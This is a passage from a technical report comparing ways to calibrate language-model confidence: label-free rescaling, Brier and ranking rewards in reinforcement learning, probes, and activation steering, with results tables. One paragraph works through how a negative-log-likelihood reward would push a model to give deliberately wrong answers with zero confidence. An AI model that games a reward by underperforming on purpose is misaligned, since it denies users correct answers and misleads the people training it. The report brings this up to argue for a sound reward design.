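On MMLU, BaseCal beat the fitted temperature by a wide margin for the other two models. With Qwen2.5-7B, re-evaluation had an ECE of 0.039, compared with 0.226 for the fitted temperature. The second figure is hard to trust, because DACA, an earlier label-free method in the same experiment, also fits a single temperature and had an ECE of 0.070, so a much better temperature existed than the supervised one. DACA chooses its temperature to match the base model's probabilities on questions where the base model and the model being calibrated agree.

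### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Many models that reason before answering learn through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier loss of the stated confidence $q$ from the reward:

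$$R = C - (q - C)^2$$

where $C$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best confidence is therefore $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Replacing the Brier loss with NLL would break the second property. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get a reward of 0. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with a confidence of 0.5, would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would therefore get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier loss avoids this because it never exceeds 1.

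Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create real uncertainty. The table compares the resulting model with a model trained on correctness alone and with three other ways of scoring that model's answers. The last two columns show average results on six other datasets.

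| Confidence score | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward, separate fine-tuned classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
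| Brier term in the reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On the other datasets it gave the best ranking and the lowest ECE, though an ECE of 0.21 is still large. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped much less than adding the Brier term to the reward, with an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA.

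The experiments don't test either of this report's baselines fairly. The probe uses only the last layer, which is usually a poor choice. Temperature scaling is missing, although the token probabilities ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than the new method did. Rescaling them might have achieved much of the calibration improvement on that dataset, but it would not have produced the new method's better ranking on the other six.

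On mathematics, the advantage over a classifier disappeared. Both had an ECE of 0.10, and the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 versus 0.67. Brief fine-tuning on worked examples of uncertainty analysis closed the AUROC gap but lowered accuracy on unrelated datasets to 43.8%, about nine points below the correctness-only model.

### When the goal is to choose which answers to keep

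A system that passes doubtful cases to a person depends mainly on how well it ranks its answers by confidence, so temperature scaling could not help Luo and colleagues reach their target of 75% accuracy on MedQA.

Their own method rewards ranking during reinforcement learning. It sorts a batch of $N$ responses from least to most confident, and the response at rank $r$ gains or loses

$$\alpha_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{1}{N-j+1}$$

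depending on whether it is right or wrong. In a batch of four, the stakes are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so a mistake in the most confident response costs eight times as much as one in the least confident. The actual batches held 1,536 responses.

Luo and colleagues measure ranking by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the average error rate as a system accepts more answers, starting with the most confident. Lower is better. On HotpotQA, their method scored 0.44, compared with 0.51 for the Brier reward and 0.56 for the correctness reward. Among the most confident tenth of answers, 66.0% were right with their method, 53.5% with the Brier reward and 45.5% with the correctness reward. However, their method had a worse ECE than the Brier reward, at 0.24 against 0.05.

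The reward should produce this result, because a response with probability $p$ of being right earns $\alpha_r(2p-1)$ on average. Any answer that is more likely right than wrong therefore receives a higher expected reward at a higher rank, whether $p$ is 0.6 or 0.9, so the reward does not tie the rank to a probability. Platt scaling on held-out answers could map the ranks to probabilities without changing their order.

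On the MedQA test set, the new method kept 3.0% of the questions and got 78.9% of those right (about 30 of 38), which meets the 75% target. The Brier reward kept 1.4% and got 72.2% right (about 13 of 18), which misses it. One more right answer would have put the Brier-trained model above the target, so this test can't separate the two methods, and the comparison on HotpotQA is better evidence.

### Choosing by access

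When only the model's text output is available, the practical approach is to grade a few hundred answers to the kind of questions the system will face, then fit Platt scaling to the stated confidence, or isotonic regression if there are many more graded answers. The fit has to be repeated when the questions change. If the stated confidence barely separates correct answers from incorrect ones, rescaling it is not worth the effort, and it is better to sample several answers or train an open-weight model to score them.

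When output probabilities are available, fitting a temperature to the option-letter probabilities on similar questions is usually enough to calibrate multiple-choice answers. For free text, P(True) with Platt scaling is a reasonable start. If nobody can grade answers but the base model is available, BaseCal's re-evaluation is better than the raw probabilities, though its scores will probably still be too high on hard questions.

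If the model's activations are available, a linear probe on a middle layer should come first. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) describes a way to make the model state such an estimate in its own words without retraining. The method trains a probe to predict accuracy, then adds a vector to the hidden states while the model states its confidence, which pushes the stated number towards the probe's estimate. The vector is the average difference between hidden states that led to high and low stated confidence on the same question. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven over the unsteered model. Because the steering aims to match the probe's estimate, an application that can display a number beside the answer could show that estimate directly instead.

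Being allowed to retrain a model matters most to a team whose users will see only the model's text. If the team already uses reinforcement learning with checkable answers, adding the Brier term requires no new labels, and a ranking reward suits a system built to withhold answers. For a finished model, probe-guided self-distillation or ConfTuner needs a simpler training setup. Any of these methods should beat a tuned mid-layer probe and Platt-scaled scores on the same held-out answers before it replaces them.
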